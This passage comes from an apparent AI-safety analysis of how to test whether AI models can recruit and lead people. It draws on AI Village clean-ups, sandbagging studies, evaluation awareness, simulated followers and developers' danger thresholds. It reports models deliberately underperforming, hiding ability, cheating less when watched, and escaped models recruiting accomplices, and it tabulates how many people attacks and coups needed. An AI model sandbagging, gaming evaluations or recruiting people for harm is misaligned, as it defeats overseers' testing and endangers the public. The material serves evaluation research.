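The natural human comparison for these trials is a competent local organizer, such as someone who runs a neighbourhood clean-up. Cities and charities often publish these organizers' results, so they are easy to find. City of Champaign's *Ashland Park HOA Holds Boneyard Community Day Cleanup* (2026) describes a residents' association in Illinois that brought out 28 volunteers. NYC H2O, which runs environmental programmes in New York, got 15 for a park in the Bronx. At the upper end, City of Champaign's *2026 Boneyard Community Day Cleanup a Success!* (2026) counts 338 people across the whole area on the same day, probably including the 28.

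| Organizer | People who came | What the organizer had to work with |
|---|---|---|
| Village agents, June 2025 | 23 | Advice from visitors, a volunteer host, someone to film the event |
| Village agents, June 2026 | 15 | A paid venue, an experienced human organizer, a newsletter |
| Residents' association, Illinois | 28 | Neighbours, several years of practice, tools and bags from the city |
| NYC H2O, Bronx | 15 | Local partner groups, help from the parks department |
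| Champaign area clean-up day | 338 | At least six public bodies working together |

By turnout alone, the agents are in the range of a small local group. This comparison probably overstates how well human organizers do, since few people publicise a clean-up that nobody came to. It also overstates the agents' ability to recruit, because guests came to their events partly to see what AIs would do, and litter clean-ups in Illinois don't have that novelty.

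Local organizers also start with relationships that the agents lacked. Norwood News' *Northwest Bronx Democrats for Change Elected Officials Volunteers Clean Up Devoe Park* (2020) describes an October 2020 clean-up where a local political club worked alongside the borough's parks commissioner, a state senator and a congressman. An organizer with those contacts can find help without a sign-up form and would be unlikely to get the park's address wrong.

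The biggest gap in the evidence is whether AI agents can keep a group of people together. The Illinois association has registered for the clean-up for several years and planned more events from May to August. Its members have found that several small clean-ups feel less overwhelming than one or two big ones. Leaders learn this sort of thing by having to bring the same people back. The Village agents haven't shown that they can bring people back, but they have hardly had the chance, because the staff usually give them a new goal every Monday.

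For a fair comparison with the June 2026 event, the human side should be a team of about four or five people, since that is how many agents shared the work. The team would need the same six days, venue, newsletter and help from Schiavo. They would also have to work from computers in a city where they knew nobody, without phone calls or meetings, and get approval before writing to strangers. Both sides should advertise the same evening of games with AI agents, so that neither has the more attractive event.

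These conditions would make the human team perform much worse than a normal local organizer. We want that handicap when testing what a model with no contacts could do. For a model that already works inside a charity, testers should instead give the agents a members' list, a phone line and the benefit of the charity's reputation.

Such a comparison wouldn't need to be very large. If the human team's follow-through rate were 42%, twice that of the agents, about 75 sign-ups on each side would usually be enough to detect the difference, provided that people decided independently whether to attend. Their decisions aren't fully independent, because friends come together and rain can keep many people at home, so each side would have to run several events.

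## When a failed leadership test is evidence of inability

Suppose a model tries to organize a park clean-up and nobody comes. The failure is evidence of inability only if a model that could lead people would probably have succeeded. If the testers had banned the model from writing to strangers, a gifted organizer might also have failed under that rule.

Suppose a developer initially gives a model a 50% chance of having the ability, and a model without the ability always fails the test. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, one failure lowers that chance to about 5%. If it would fail 60% of the time, one failure lowers the chance only to about 38%. Repeating the test helps little when the same obstacle causes every failure.

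### Testing the whole task or one skill

In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake and colleagues distinguish direct from indirect inability arguments. They write about models that manipulate their developer's staff, but the distinction applies equally well to leadership.

In a direct argument, the evidence is that the model fails at the whole task in a realistic setting. These tests need human participants and should cover many sorts of people and situations. In an indirect argument, the evidence is that the model lacks a skill the task requires. Dassanayake and colleagues list three such skills for manipulation: awareness of its own situation, strategic planning, and theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want.

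They consider indirect arguments weaker because these depend on the extra assumption that the list of skills covers every way of doing the task. A model might also make up for a weak skill with a strong one. For example, a model that understands people well but plans badly might still manipulate someone in a short conversation.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows how an indirect argument can go wrong. In its experiment, a persuader had to persuade a partner to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knew everything about the proposals and the partner knew only part, so the best approach was to reveal some facts and withhold others. In the hard version, the persuader also had to find out what the partner knew and wanted.

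When the partner was a program that answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, OpenAI's o3 won 6% of the hard games, no better than random play, and people won 29%. When the partners were people with assigned preferences, o3 won 51% and human persuaders won 34%. When those partners followed their own preferences, o3 won 43% and human persuaders won 37%. Chance could explain o3's lead over human persuaders in both tests with human partners, but o3 clearly did better than random play in them.

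Human partners often said what they wanted without being asked. With partners who had been assigned preferences, o3 asked about their knowledge or wishes only 0.4 times per hard game. The program would have accepted o3's proposal in 2% of those games. A developer who took the 6% as proof that o3 couldn't influence people would have been wrong.

Indirect arguments are probably even weaker for leadership, because a leader who lacks a skill can rely on a follower who has it, as the AI Village's agents did when Schiavo hosted their June 2026 event. Tests of single skills are more useful as a warning, because once a model starts to pass them, there is one less reason to think it harmless.

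### How many failures are enough

As an example of a standard for direct tests, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. A model with a success rate of *p* fails *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. To meet the standard without a single success, testers need enough trials to bring this probability down to 1% when *p* is 0.1%:

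*trials = ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603*

If the model succeeds once, the number rises to about 6,600.

A persuasion test can reach these numbers because each trial is one conversation, whereas each trial in a leadership test is a whole group or campaign. If every campaign took six days, like the AI Village's June event, running 4,603 in a row would take about 76 years. Testers could run them at the same time, but with 70 sign-ups per campaign, they would need more than 320,000 people.

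With fewer campaigns, testers can rule out only higher success rates:

| Campaigns, all failed | Success rate ruled out with 95% confidence | With 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | above 45% | above 60% |
| 20 | above 14% | above 21% |
| 100 | above 3.0% | above 4.5% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | above 0.46% |
| 4,603 | above 0.07% | above 0.10% |

A study of twenty campaigns would be expensive, and even if all of them failed, the true success rate could still be nearly 14%. At that rate, a model that tried five times would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. Even a rate of 0.1% gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts, so the example standard may be too lenient for a model that can run many campaigns at once. The standard is more reasonable for secret plans, where an early failure could alert the police.

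The table also assumes the campaigns are independent. Suppose the 20 campaigns come in four batches of five, and each batch shares a city, a host and instructions. If the campaigns in a batch always succeed or fail together, the testers effectively have four trials and can rule out only success rates above 53%.

Short tests are much cheaper. Weidmann, Xu and Deming paid $114 to test one leader with six human groups. At that rate, 4,603 groups would cost about $87,000, which a large developer could easily afford. But a capable model would solve some of the puzzles in these tests, so testers would compare average scores rather than wait for a first success. The tests are also very different from a campaign, since they involve three people sharing clues for a few minutes.

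A sensible compromise is to run a few dozen campaigns and measure several things in each, such as how many people agree to help, turn up and return. One campaign can supply hundreds of observations. Observations from the same campaign aren't independent, so testers would still need campaigns in several places.

### Weak elicitation and refusal

A model may score badly because the testers set it up badly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* quotes results for OpenAI's model on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models handle unfamiliar environments. Astra scored 63% with one version of the software that connects a model to the test and 99% with another. GPT-5's results in managing simulated projects also depended heavily on its set-up.

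Clymer and colleagues prefer to draw out more ability by training the model on human demonstrations rather than with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning strengthens the successful behaviour the model happens to try, but doesn't directly encourage it to look for better strategies. For leadership, the demonstrations would have to cover months of messages, calls and changes of plan by organizers who work in very different ways. They also couldn't show the model how to lead by holding thousands of conversations at once, which only a model can do.

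Developers train models not to manipulate people, so a model may also fail a test by refusing a task it could do. Dassanayake and colleagues suggest testing a version trained to follow instructions but not trained to refuse, giving the model extra training in manipulation, or using jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's restrictions.

These methods are easiest to check when the model refuses openly. But a model that has learned not to pester people may fail to follow up with a volunteer who has stopped replying, without ever declining a request. A tester could easily mistake this restraint for incompetence. Testers could check for restraint by telling the model to send three reminders and seeing whether attendance rises.

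### Sandbagging

A model could also fail on purpose. Taylor, Black and colleagues tested whether evaluators would notice in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). One team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, but classified only one of the five correctly.

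In the next phase, the second team could train the models, but it still classified only two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task did restore the sandbagging models' full performance. It sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. Training the models not to refuse didn't work, and neither did training them on different tasks.

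The successful method is hard to apply to leadership because Taylor and colleagues used tests with clear right answers, and there is no single correct way to keep volunteers coming for two months. They also caution that models trained to underperform unless given a password may be easier to fix than models that deliberately underperform without such training.

How well training removes sandbagging also depends on the supervisor, the person or model that provides the answers the AI learns from. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* describes an experiment in which using a very weak supervisor cut the share of ability that training recovered from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. Experts can check a proof but often disagree about whether a manager handled a quarrel well, so supervision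 for leadership would probably be weak.

Testers also can't easily recognize deliberate failure from the results. On a multiple-choice test, someone who does worse than random guessing must know some of the answers and be avoiding them. Psychologists use this check to catch people faking memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied it to small language models instructed to do badly. The models favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers, and this hid what they knew. The check can't be used on a leadership test, because a task like organizing a clean-up has no score to expect from random guessing.

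According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model's actions alone may not show whether a poor result was intentional. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without being detected when testers told it to. This is evidence that the model can sandbag, but not that it does so unprompted.

Models increasingly detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest setting. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that hints about a test's consequences can lower scores even in models not trained to deceive. On programming tasks, models wrote correct code even after stating that they would underperform. Leading people happens mostly in ordinary language, so leadership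 tests may lack this protection against underperformance.

A model can notice a test without hiding an ability. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* distinguishes tests of what a model can do, where the danger is sandbagging, from tests of what it would do, where the danger is that it behaves better than usual. In a test of the second kind, adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark cut cheating by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% to 7% (peralice, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 noticed tests much more often than earlier models, but that this had so far changed its behaviour only modestly.

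A model can find mistakes in a simulated company that reveal the simulation. Real campaigns, such as a clean-up with real volunteers, have an advantage because nothing in them is simulated, though the model may still guess that its performance is being scored.

Dassanayake and colleagues describe another check for sandbagging, in which testers add random noise to a model's weights. The noise should make an honest model steadily worse, but a sandbagging model may improve at first because the noise disrupts the sandbagging before it damages the underlying ability. Each level of noise would need its own set of groups, so testers would probably have to use simulated followers.

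### Rules, disclosure and time

The AI Village's agents needed permission to write to strangers, which an escaped model wouldn't need. To remove this handicap, testers could recruit people who agree in advance to receive unexpected requests over the next year, without knowing when or from whom. The model could then approach them as strangers. But people who sign up for such a study are probably more obliging than average.

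Telling followers that their leader is an AI may also lower the model's score, since Li and Bitterly found that people trust AI managers less. Moore and colleagues didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI until afterwards. Waiting works for a short text conversation, but during a campaign that lasts months, someone will eventually ask to meet the organizer. The testers would then have to either let the model lie or have it reveal that it is an AI. They could at least measure the effect of disclosure by telling half of the groups at the start that their leader is an AI.

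Short tests may miss a model that wins people's trust slowly. Longer tests fix this, but their results can be out of date before they are ready. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by 1 December AISI had published results for its successor. A six-month study of Astra would have ended in March 2027.

Dassanayake and colleagues recommend stricter pass marks that leave a buffer for improvements after the test. Nobody has measured how large the buffer should be for leadership, and Astra's jump from 63% to 99% suggests that software alone can make a big difference. Developers can retest a model regularly and withdraw it if it improves too much, but only if they have kept its weights secure.

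### Conditions that make a model look too strong

Human support, novelty, friendly followers and harmless goals probably all raised the AI Village's results. A model asking people to do something dangerous might have none of these advantages.

In an inability argument, it is safer for a model's score to be too high than too low. A score that is too high may lead a developer to abandon a true claim of inability, while one that is too low may lead the developer to rely on a false claim. Testing the model under helpful conditions can also strengthen the argument. If a model has a good venue, a willing host and an attractive cause, and still can't get ten people into a room, its failure is much stronger evidence of inability than a failure without that help.

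A developer who wants to defend premise 5, that a model could not get people to do the work for it, should therefore make the test generous to the model. If a test both helps and hinders the model, for example by providing an experienced host but banning outreach, the result is much harder to interpret because nobody knows which effect is larger.

Testers who want a realistic estimate should instead remove the advantages one at a time. They could give only half of the groups a human helper, or hold the same event three times for the same audience and count only the third, when the novelty has worn off. Removing friendliness is harder. Moore and colleagues used a program as an unhelpful partner, but it was so much less forthcoming than a real person that o3 looked far weaker than it was.

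### Simulated followers

Language models can play the followers at a fraction of the cost of people, without the risk of fatigue or harm. Human leaders' performance with AI groups has a 0.81 correlation with their performance with human groups, which is a good reason to take such tests seriously. More broadly, *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) cites a project in which simulated subjects reproduced about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments.

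But *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) notes that simulations can get the direction of an effect right and its size wrong. Personal reminders may raise attendance among both real and simulated volunteers, but a developer also needs to know whether the increase is 2 percentage points or 20.

Simulated people also vary too little. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) found that models could reproduce a group's overall cooperation, but not the range of individual behaviour, in a game where players in a network chose whether to cooperate with their neighbours. A simulated group may lack the one exceptional person a campaign can depend on, such as Alice, who organized a group for the AI Village's park clean-up, or an informer who goes to the police.

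Models often cooperate too readily. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites research in which models were more cooperative and altruistic than the median person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) tested small open models on a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate. People cooperated considerably more when they kept the same partner than when their partners changed. Most of the models cooperated at a high rate either way, or cooperated more with changing partners. If models like these played the followers in a leadership test, keeping the team together would be weak evidence of the leader's ability.

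Volunteers' most important decision is often whether to leave, and simulations seem especially poor at reproducing it. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. At several points in a sample of these, Chen had a model write the customer's next message and compared it with the real one.

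The model imitated eventual buyers almost perfectly. Among people who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, but only 13.5% of the simulated ones did. The simulated customers were also nearly twice as likely to appear to be considering the purchase. When Chen told the model that it could be uninterested or impatient, the simulated customers became less keen overall but still didn't lose interest where real customers did. A leader tested on such followers would appear to keep volunteers who in reality would have stopped replying.

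Using a better model as the follower may not solve this. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 simulators play customers in 165 customer service tasks. The best simulator scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to real customers, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the agent made a mistake, simulated customers tended to change course quietly, while real ones would complain.

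Simulated followers can be too cooperative, but they can also be harder to work with than real people, so failure with them is not always strong evidence of inability. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated customers with American participants. On tasks where agents never succeeded with simulated customers, they succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where they succeeded about 60% of the time with simulated customers, they succeeded only 39.0% of the time with people. Real people may sometimes help an agent by explaining a problem in a new way, as the Stockholm baristas did when they corrected their AI manager.

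*Persuasive and Compliant Tendencies Predict Group Decision-Making in Humans and Language Models* (2026) reports that people scored closer to the compliant end of a questionnaire than the models did, so not every measure shows models to be more compliant than people.

Simulated followers are therefore most useful for comparisons that don't require an accurate success rate. Testers could try 50 versions of a model's instructions on simulated groups, then test the best three on real groups. A score from simulated followers alone shouldn't count as direct evidence for premise 5.

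### Causes that testers cannot recruit for

Testers can't ethically invite people to join a real plan to cause harm. Some might carry it out, and the group could outlast the test. If the testers told people in advance that the cause was fake, nobody would risk anything by joining, and the result would be weak evidence about a real plan.

Milder concealment can be acceptable. An ethics board approved Moore and colleagues' experiment with human partners, although participants learned only afterwards whether they had been talking to an AI. The participants were adults paid to discuss policy proposals, and they mainly risked losing a small bonus. A campaign also affects people who never agreed to take part, such as the family of a volunteer who gives up every weekend for it.

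Testers can run some experiments on simulated people that would be unethical with real people. They could then use harmless experiments on both groups to adjust the simulated results. Suppose 20% of real people and 40% of simulated people agree to help with a harmless project, and 4% of simulated people agree to help with a harmful one. If the simulation doubles both rates, about 2% of real people would agree to help with the harmful project. But this assumption is doubtful, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests that an angry or greedy person might accept.

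A harmless project with real people can test much of what a harmful one would need, including recruiting strangers, dividing up the work and replacing people who leave. Testers could add odd but safe requests, such as asking volunteers to move a sealed box from one locker to another without telling them why. They would count how many volunteers do it, how many ask why, and how many report the request to a human contact whose number everyone has. If most volunteers refuse or report it, the model would probably have even more trouble getting people to carry out an obviously dangerous request.

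An important exception to this inference is that people who would never give up a Saturday to pick up litter might take serious risks for money or to hurt someone they hate. A model that can't recruit enough volunteers for a park clean-up could still find three people with a grudge against the same company. A developer who uses failed clean-ups as evidence of inability would need separate evidence about such people, perhaps from research on how criminal and extremist groups recruit.

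## How much measured ability would defeat the claim

A developer can set a danger threshold for leadership ability by starting from a catastrophe and working out how many people a model would need, how skilled they would have to be, how long they would have to keep working, and whether they would have to know what the work was for. The answers differ so much between kinds of catastrophe that any single threshold would be wrong for most of them.

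### How many people a catastrophe needs

How much measured ability would defeat the claim depends largely on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European legal requirements, also covers single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

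Two men carried out the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, which killed 168 people, and a third knew of the plan and told nobody. If the danger threshold is 50 deaths, a model might need only one or two accomplices, and a test of whether it can attract a large audience would be irrelevant.

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people. The 9/11 Commission's report (2004) counts 19 hijackers, backed by planners and financiers, and estimates that the plot cost $400,000 to $500,000. Most of the hijackers knew they had volunteered for a suicide mission but learned the details late. Many participants may therefore know only part of the aim, even in a small plot.

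Larger groups haven't always done more harm. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan and a great deal of money when it released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Five members, each with a driver, carried out the attack, which killed more than a dozen people. The cult's attempts at biological weapons failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig et al., 2011) attributes these failures partly to the cult's hierarchy, which made weapons programmes easy to start and fund but gave control to people with poor judgement. A model that lacks technical skill could have the same problem, because it would have to decide which experts to trust.

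Size is also a poor guide to the success of coups. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global Instances of Coups from 1950 to 2010*, counted 457 attempts, about half of them successful. Around 70 Libyan officers and enlisted men took power in 1969. In Turkey, by the army's count, 8,651 of its personnel took part in the failed coup of July 2016. An officer had warned the intelligence service that afternoon, and the plotters started hours early. Officers mainly bring the troops under their command to a coup, so a model would have to win over people who already hold the right positions.

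Mass movements are far larger. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth found that governments almost never survived a nonviolent campaign whose peak participation reached 3.5% of the population, or 350,000 people in a country of ten million. Chenoweth later noted exceptions in Brunei and Bahrain, and many campaigns won with fewer people. Most of these movements were far from catastrophic, but they suggest roughly how many followers a model would need to overturn a government openly.

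The table gives rough ranges for four kinds of harm. They are judgements based partly on these cases, and no source proposes them.

| Harm | People needed | Skill | Time | Secrecy | Must they know the aim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft or sabotage by an insider | 1 to 5 | Access matters most | Days to months | High | No, if the request looks normal |
| Mass-casualty attack | 2 to a few dozen | A few specialists | Months to years | High | The core group must |
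| Coup | Dozens to thousands | Officers with troops | Months of planning, hours of action | High until it starts | The organizers must, most soldiers needn't |
| Mass movement | Hundreds of thousands | Many local organizers | Months to years | Low | They know the public aim, which may not be the model's |

These cases leave out groups that broke up or that the police caught early, so they may make such plans look easier than they are. But a model could do the planning, accounting and translation that some members of past groups did, so it might need fewer people.

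### From people to a score

Running the mobilization formula backwards gives the share of suitable people who must agree and follow through:

*rate needed = people needed / suitable people within reach*

Suppose a model can talk to 100,000 people, one in 1,000 of whom has some scarce skill. In a second case, the model has two million users in a country of ten million.

| Plan | People needed | Suitable people within reach | Rate needed |
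|---|---|---|---|
| Simple errands | 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% |
| Specialist work | 3 | 100 | 3% |
| Open mass movement | 350,000 | 2 million | 17.5% |

For the errands, the rate is so low that a developer could hardly prove that a model is below it, because testers would need about 15,000 conversations without a success. An inability argument for such a plan would need other support, such as evidence that untrained people can't do the dangerous part.

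Recruiting three specialists requires a success rate 150 times higher than recruiting twenty errand-runners, because there are so few suitable specialists. The model could also face up to 97 refusals, any of which could lead to a report.

A test of a model's ability to recruit accomplices should therefore measure how well it recruits people with particular skills. Testers could ask the model to recruit electricians or statisticians for a demanding but harmless unpaid project, then count how many join and how many are still working after several months. They would also check whether the model can tell which recruits are competent and which are only confident, which Aum's leaders apparently couldn't do.

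For a mass movement, it is useful to measure how many people turn up, how many come back, and whether followers begin to recruit and organize others. A model might bring 5,000 people to a rally but be unable to find one locksmith who would keep a secret for it, while another might be bad with crowds but very good at winning the trust of three lonely engineers. Averaging a model's scores for mobilizing crowds and for winning individuals' trust would hide both dangers.

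### The levels that companies have set

OpenAI once had a threshold based on a comparison with an influential person. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (December 2023) set four levels for persuasion. A model was at Low if its content was about as persuasive as a low-quality article, and at Medium if it matched typical human writing or a conversation with a typical person. At High, it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". At Critical, it could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI would release a model only if it was at Medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing one that remained at Critical.

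"Country-wide change agent" suggests someone like a national campaigner, but OpenAI doesn't define the term in its table. OpenAI adds only that a model at that level could dramatically affect elections. The comparison also covers only persuasion, which is one part of leading people.

Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI's recent models had reached Medium by April 2025. Current models would probably be above that level, since AI has now outdone elite debaters in text conversations. Nobody can say whether they would be at High, because nobody has measured a country-wide change agent.

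The 2023 framework came closer to addressing leadership in its section on autonomy. OpenAI explained the Critical level there partly by the worry that a model able to survive on its own could make plans that included orchestrating tasks on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelance work. That would mean hiring and directing people, but OpenAI didn't set a threshold for how many people the model would have to direct or how well.

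OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. A harm is net new if nobody could have caused it in that way, or on that scale, without advanced AI. OpenAI concluded that persuasion didn't meet these criteria, and that many of its problems needed society-wide solutions. Fortune (2025) reports that the company planned to rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning, and on monitoring how people used its models after release.

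Leadership ability might fail the same criteria, because people have always been able to organize and a movement that takes two years to grow gives others time to respond. But a small group that a model recruits in secret could act in a day, and thousands of recruiters working at once toward one goal would be new. Premise 5, the claim that a model could not get people to do the work for it, also has to cover models that have escaped or are misleading their developer's staff, and terms of service do not restrain those models.

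The 2025 version mentions influence over people under "Long-range Autonomy", a model's ability to carry out a long harmful plan without human direction. The definition includes successful social engineering, or tricking people into giving help or access. OpenAI treats Long-range Autonomy as a research subject and sets no threshold for it.

OpenAI still used this version to classify its Astra model in September 2026. A month earlier, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) had said that the company would revise the framework.

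Manipulation returned as a category in OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework, which the company describes as a public account of how its practices meet new laws (OpenAI, 2026). But OpenAI sets no levels for manipulation and believes that monitoring after release may deal with it better than testing beforehand.

For loss of control, the same document does use human baselines. A model reaches the second of three tiers when its impact on complex, sustained tasks is broadly equal to an expert's and it can reliably evade detection. At the top tier, it surpasses the most expert humans on most complex projects and can gain resources even when people are actively trying to stop it. A developer could adapt these tiers to leadership. OpenAI's examples for the lower two tiers are mainly software projects and evading tests, and a good score on those is weak evidence that anyone would follow the model.

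Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework. Under the current version of the *Frontier Safety Framework*, 3.1 (Google DeepMind, 2026), a model reaches the level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause additional severe harm. The company calls the level exploratory. It recommends moderate security for such models because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

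"Additional" here means compared with a world without generative AI, so the level doesn't depend on matching any particular group of people. To study manipulation, Google DeepMind (2026) randomly assigned some participants to a condition without AI and others to conditions in which a model steered them. This is a sound way to find out whether a model makes things worse, but it doesn't show how the model would compare with a person trying to do the same thing.

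Google DeepMind also treats manipulation as misuse, in which a person uses the model to cause harm. A model that recruits people for its own plan is a different threat, and could be dangerous even if no user wanted it to. None of these OpenAI and Google DeepMind documents sets a threshold for the ability to lead groups.

Two academic works come closer to describing the ability. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) lists political strategy among the capabilities that could make a model dangerous, meaning the social understanding and planning needed to gain and use political influence where many people are involved. It suggests, as an example, that such a model might do well in forecasting competitions about world affairs or negotiations. But good forecasters often lead nobody, and the entry gives no level at which a model becomes dangerous.

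In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith uses a much higher standard. The systems that worry Carlsmith outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. They can also make plans and understand how gaining power would serve their goals. This standard defines which systems Carlsmith's argument covers. It wasn't made to be a danger threshold, and it doesn't imply that weaker systems are safe.

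### The median manager, the volunteer organizer and the elite leader

A developer could say that premise 5 fails when a model matches the median manager, when it matches a competent volunteer organizer, or only when it matches an elite leader. No source proposes any of these rules for leadership ability, so the comparison below is a suggestion based on the human evidence.

**The median manager.** The case for this rule is that most harmful plans need only competent coordination, which median managers provide every day. A better leader would add little to routine work. At the service company that Lazear and colleagues studied, a top 1% boss got only about a tenth more from a team than the median boss. This baseline is also practical to measure.

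The main objection to this threshold is that a model could match human managers, who start with paid staff, and still be unable to recruit anyone by itself. Models might also be close to the threshold already, since an AI manager has improved human teams' performance through communication alone. If harmless commercial models regularly cross it, developers may get used to explaining the result away, and might then do the same with a dangerous model.

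**The competent volunteer organizer.** By this baseline, the claim fails if a model recruits and keeps unpaid people as well as, say, the median organizer who has held a local group together for a year. The one-year requirement excludes people who tried once and gave up, without limiting the baseline to famous successes. Such an organizer also works in conditions closer to those an escaped model would face.

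A model might score lower than a human organizer because the organizer usually has neighbours, a reputation and a body, but these advantages matter little if the model can hire someone to attend meetings. Also, nobody has yet given organizers and models the same task under the same conditions.

**The elite leader.** The best argument for this rule comes from history. Millions of people can manage a team or run a campaign, and some of them must be malicious, yet catastrophes are rare. Perhaps ordinary leadership ability isn't enough to cause one. Google DeepMind used similar reasoning about stealth in its case for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

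Most able organizers don't want to cause a catastrophe, but an inability argument has to assume that the model does. Suppose a country has a million competent organizers and one of them wants to kill thousands of people. If that organizer had a 10% chance of success, the country would most likely never see such a catastrophe in that person's lifetime, even though the ability was dangerous. A model with the same ability and goal could make many attempts.

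Elite leaders are also too few to measure well, and their results depend a lot on circumstances, so the developer would be relying on a threshold that no test could establish.

Of the other two rules, the manager rule fits a model that an owner has put in charge of staff, and the organizer rule fits one that would have to find its own followers. A developer who can't exclude either situation should apply both rules, and give up premise 5 for any situation where the model crosses the threshold for that situation's rule.

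### A lower warning level

A model may have reached the danger threshold months before a test shows it. Google DeepMind therefore sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, which are meant to trigger early enough that a model won't reach the critical level before the next full assessment. If faster progress makes this safety buffer too small, the company may test more often or move the alert threshold.

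The same idea would work for leadership. Suppose competent organizers keep an average of 12 people active for 12 weeks, and the developer makes that the danger threshold. The warning level has to allow for improvement before the next test, for better software or instructions than the testers tried, and for error in the measurement:

*warning level = danger threshold / (improvement × better set-up × measurement error)*

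If the model's result could double before the next test, a better set-up could raise it by half, and the true figure could be 30% above the measured one, then the warning level is 12 / (2 × 1.5 × 1.3), or about 3 people. These factors are invented, since nobody has measured them for leadership, but they show that a few moderate uncertainties can put the warning level at about a quarter of the threshold.

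OpenAI similarly regards the best performance its testers get from a model as a lower bound on what the model can do. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

A harmless model will sometimes trigger a low warning level. That is tolerable if the response is more tests and a start on other safeguards. Tying an automatic ban to that level would be a bad idea, because it would give developers a strong reason to make the test harder to pass.

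### Whether reach and money should lower the threshold

A model that can reach far more people than any human organizer may warrant a lower threshold, but how much lower would depend on the plan. Reach helps a secret plan much less than an open one, and it helps little when only 100 people have the skill the plan requires.

Money also helps more with plans that rely on ordinary-looking work, which is easy to buy. Specialists who knew they were helping to cause a catastrophe might refuse at any price, although a few might accept.

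The cleanest solution is to define the threshold by the result, such as the number of people still working after 12 weeks, and to test the model with the reach and budget it would have in the situation under study. A well-funded model then scores higher against the same threshold, so lowering the threshold as well would count the advantage twice.

Testers can't always match the number of people a model would reach in deployment. They might have 500 participants when the deployed model has a million users. In that case they should measure the success rate and calculate how many people the model would recruit at full scale. The result will be uncertain, because the participants may be easier or harder to recruit than other users.

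### One model under the three rules

Suppose a developer tests a model in a dozen towns. In each town, the model has 12 weeks to recruit volunteers and keep them working on a repair project. Competent local organizers do the same in other towns, under the same rules about whom they may contact. In a second set of towns, the testers add opposition by having a rival project try to recruit the volunteers and by paying one member of each group to spread doubts.

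| Average per town | Model | Competent organizer |
|---|---|---|
| People who agree to help | 60 | 40 |
| Follow-through rate | 25% | 50% |
| People who start work | 15 | 20 |
| Still active after 12 weeks | 6 | 12 |
| Cost per person still active | $90 | $400 |
| Human support | A host for 5 hours a week | None |
| Still active after 12 weeks, with opposition | 2 | 9 |

The developer also has the model lead paid teams. These teams score 0.05 standard deviations below teams led by median managers, with a margin of error of 0.15.

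Under the manager rule, the claim fails. The model scores slightly lower than the median manager, but the difference is well within the margin of error, so the developer can't rule out that the model is as good as a typical manager. The model's poor record with volunteers doesn't change this, because a model with a manager's job wouldn't need volunteers.

Under the organizer rule, the claim still holds, because in any one town the model keeps half as many people as an organizer does, and less than a quarter as many under opposition. But the model's 6 people is twice the warning level of 3, so the developer should already be preparing other arguments.

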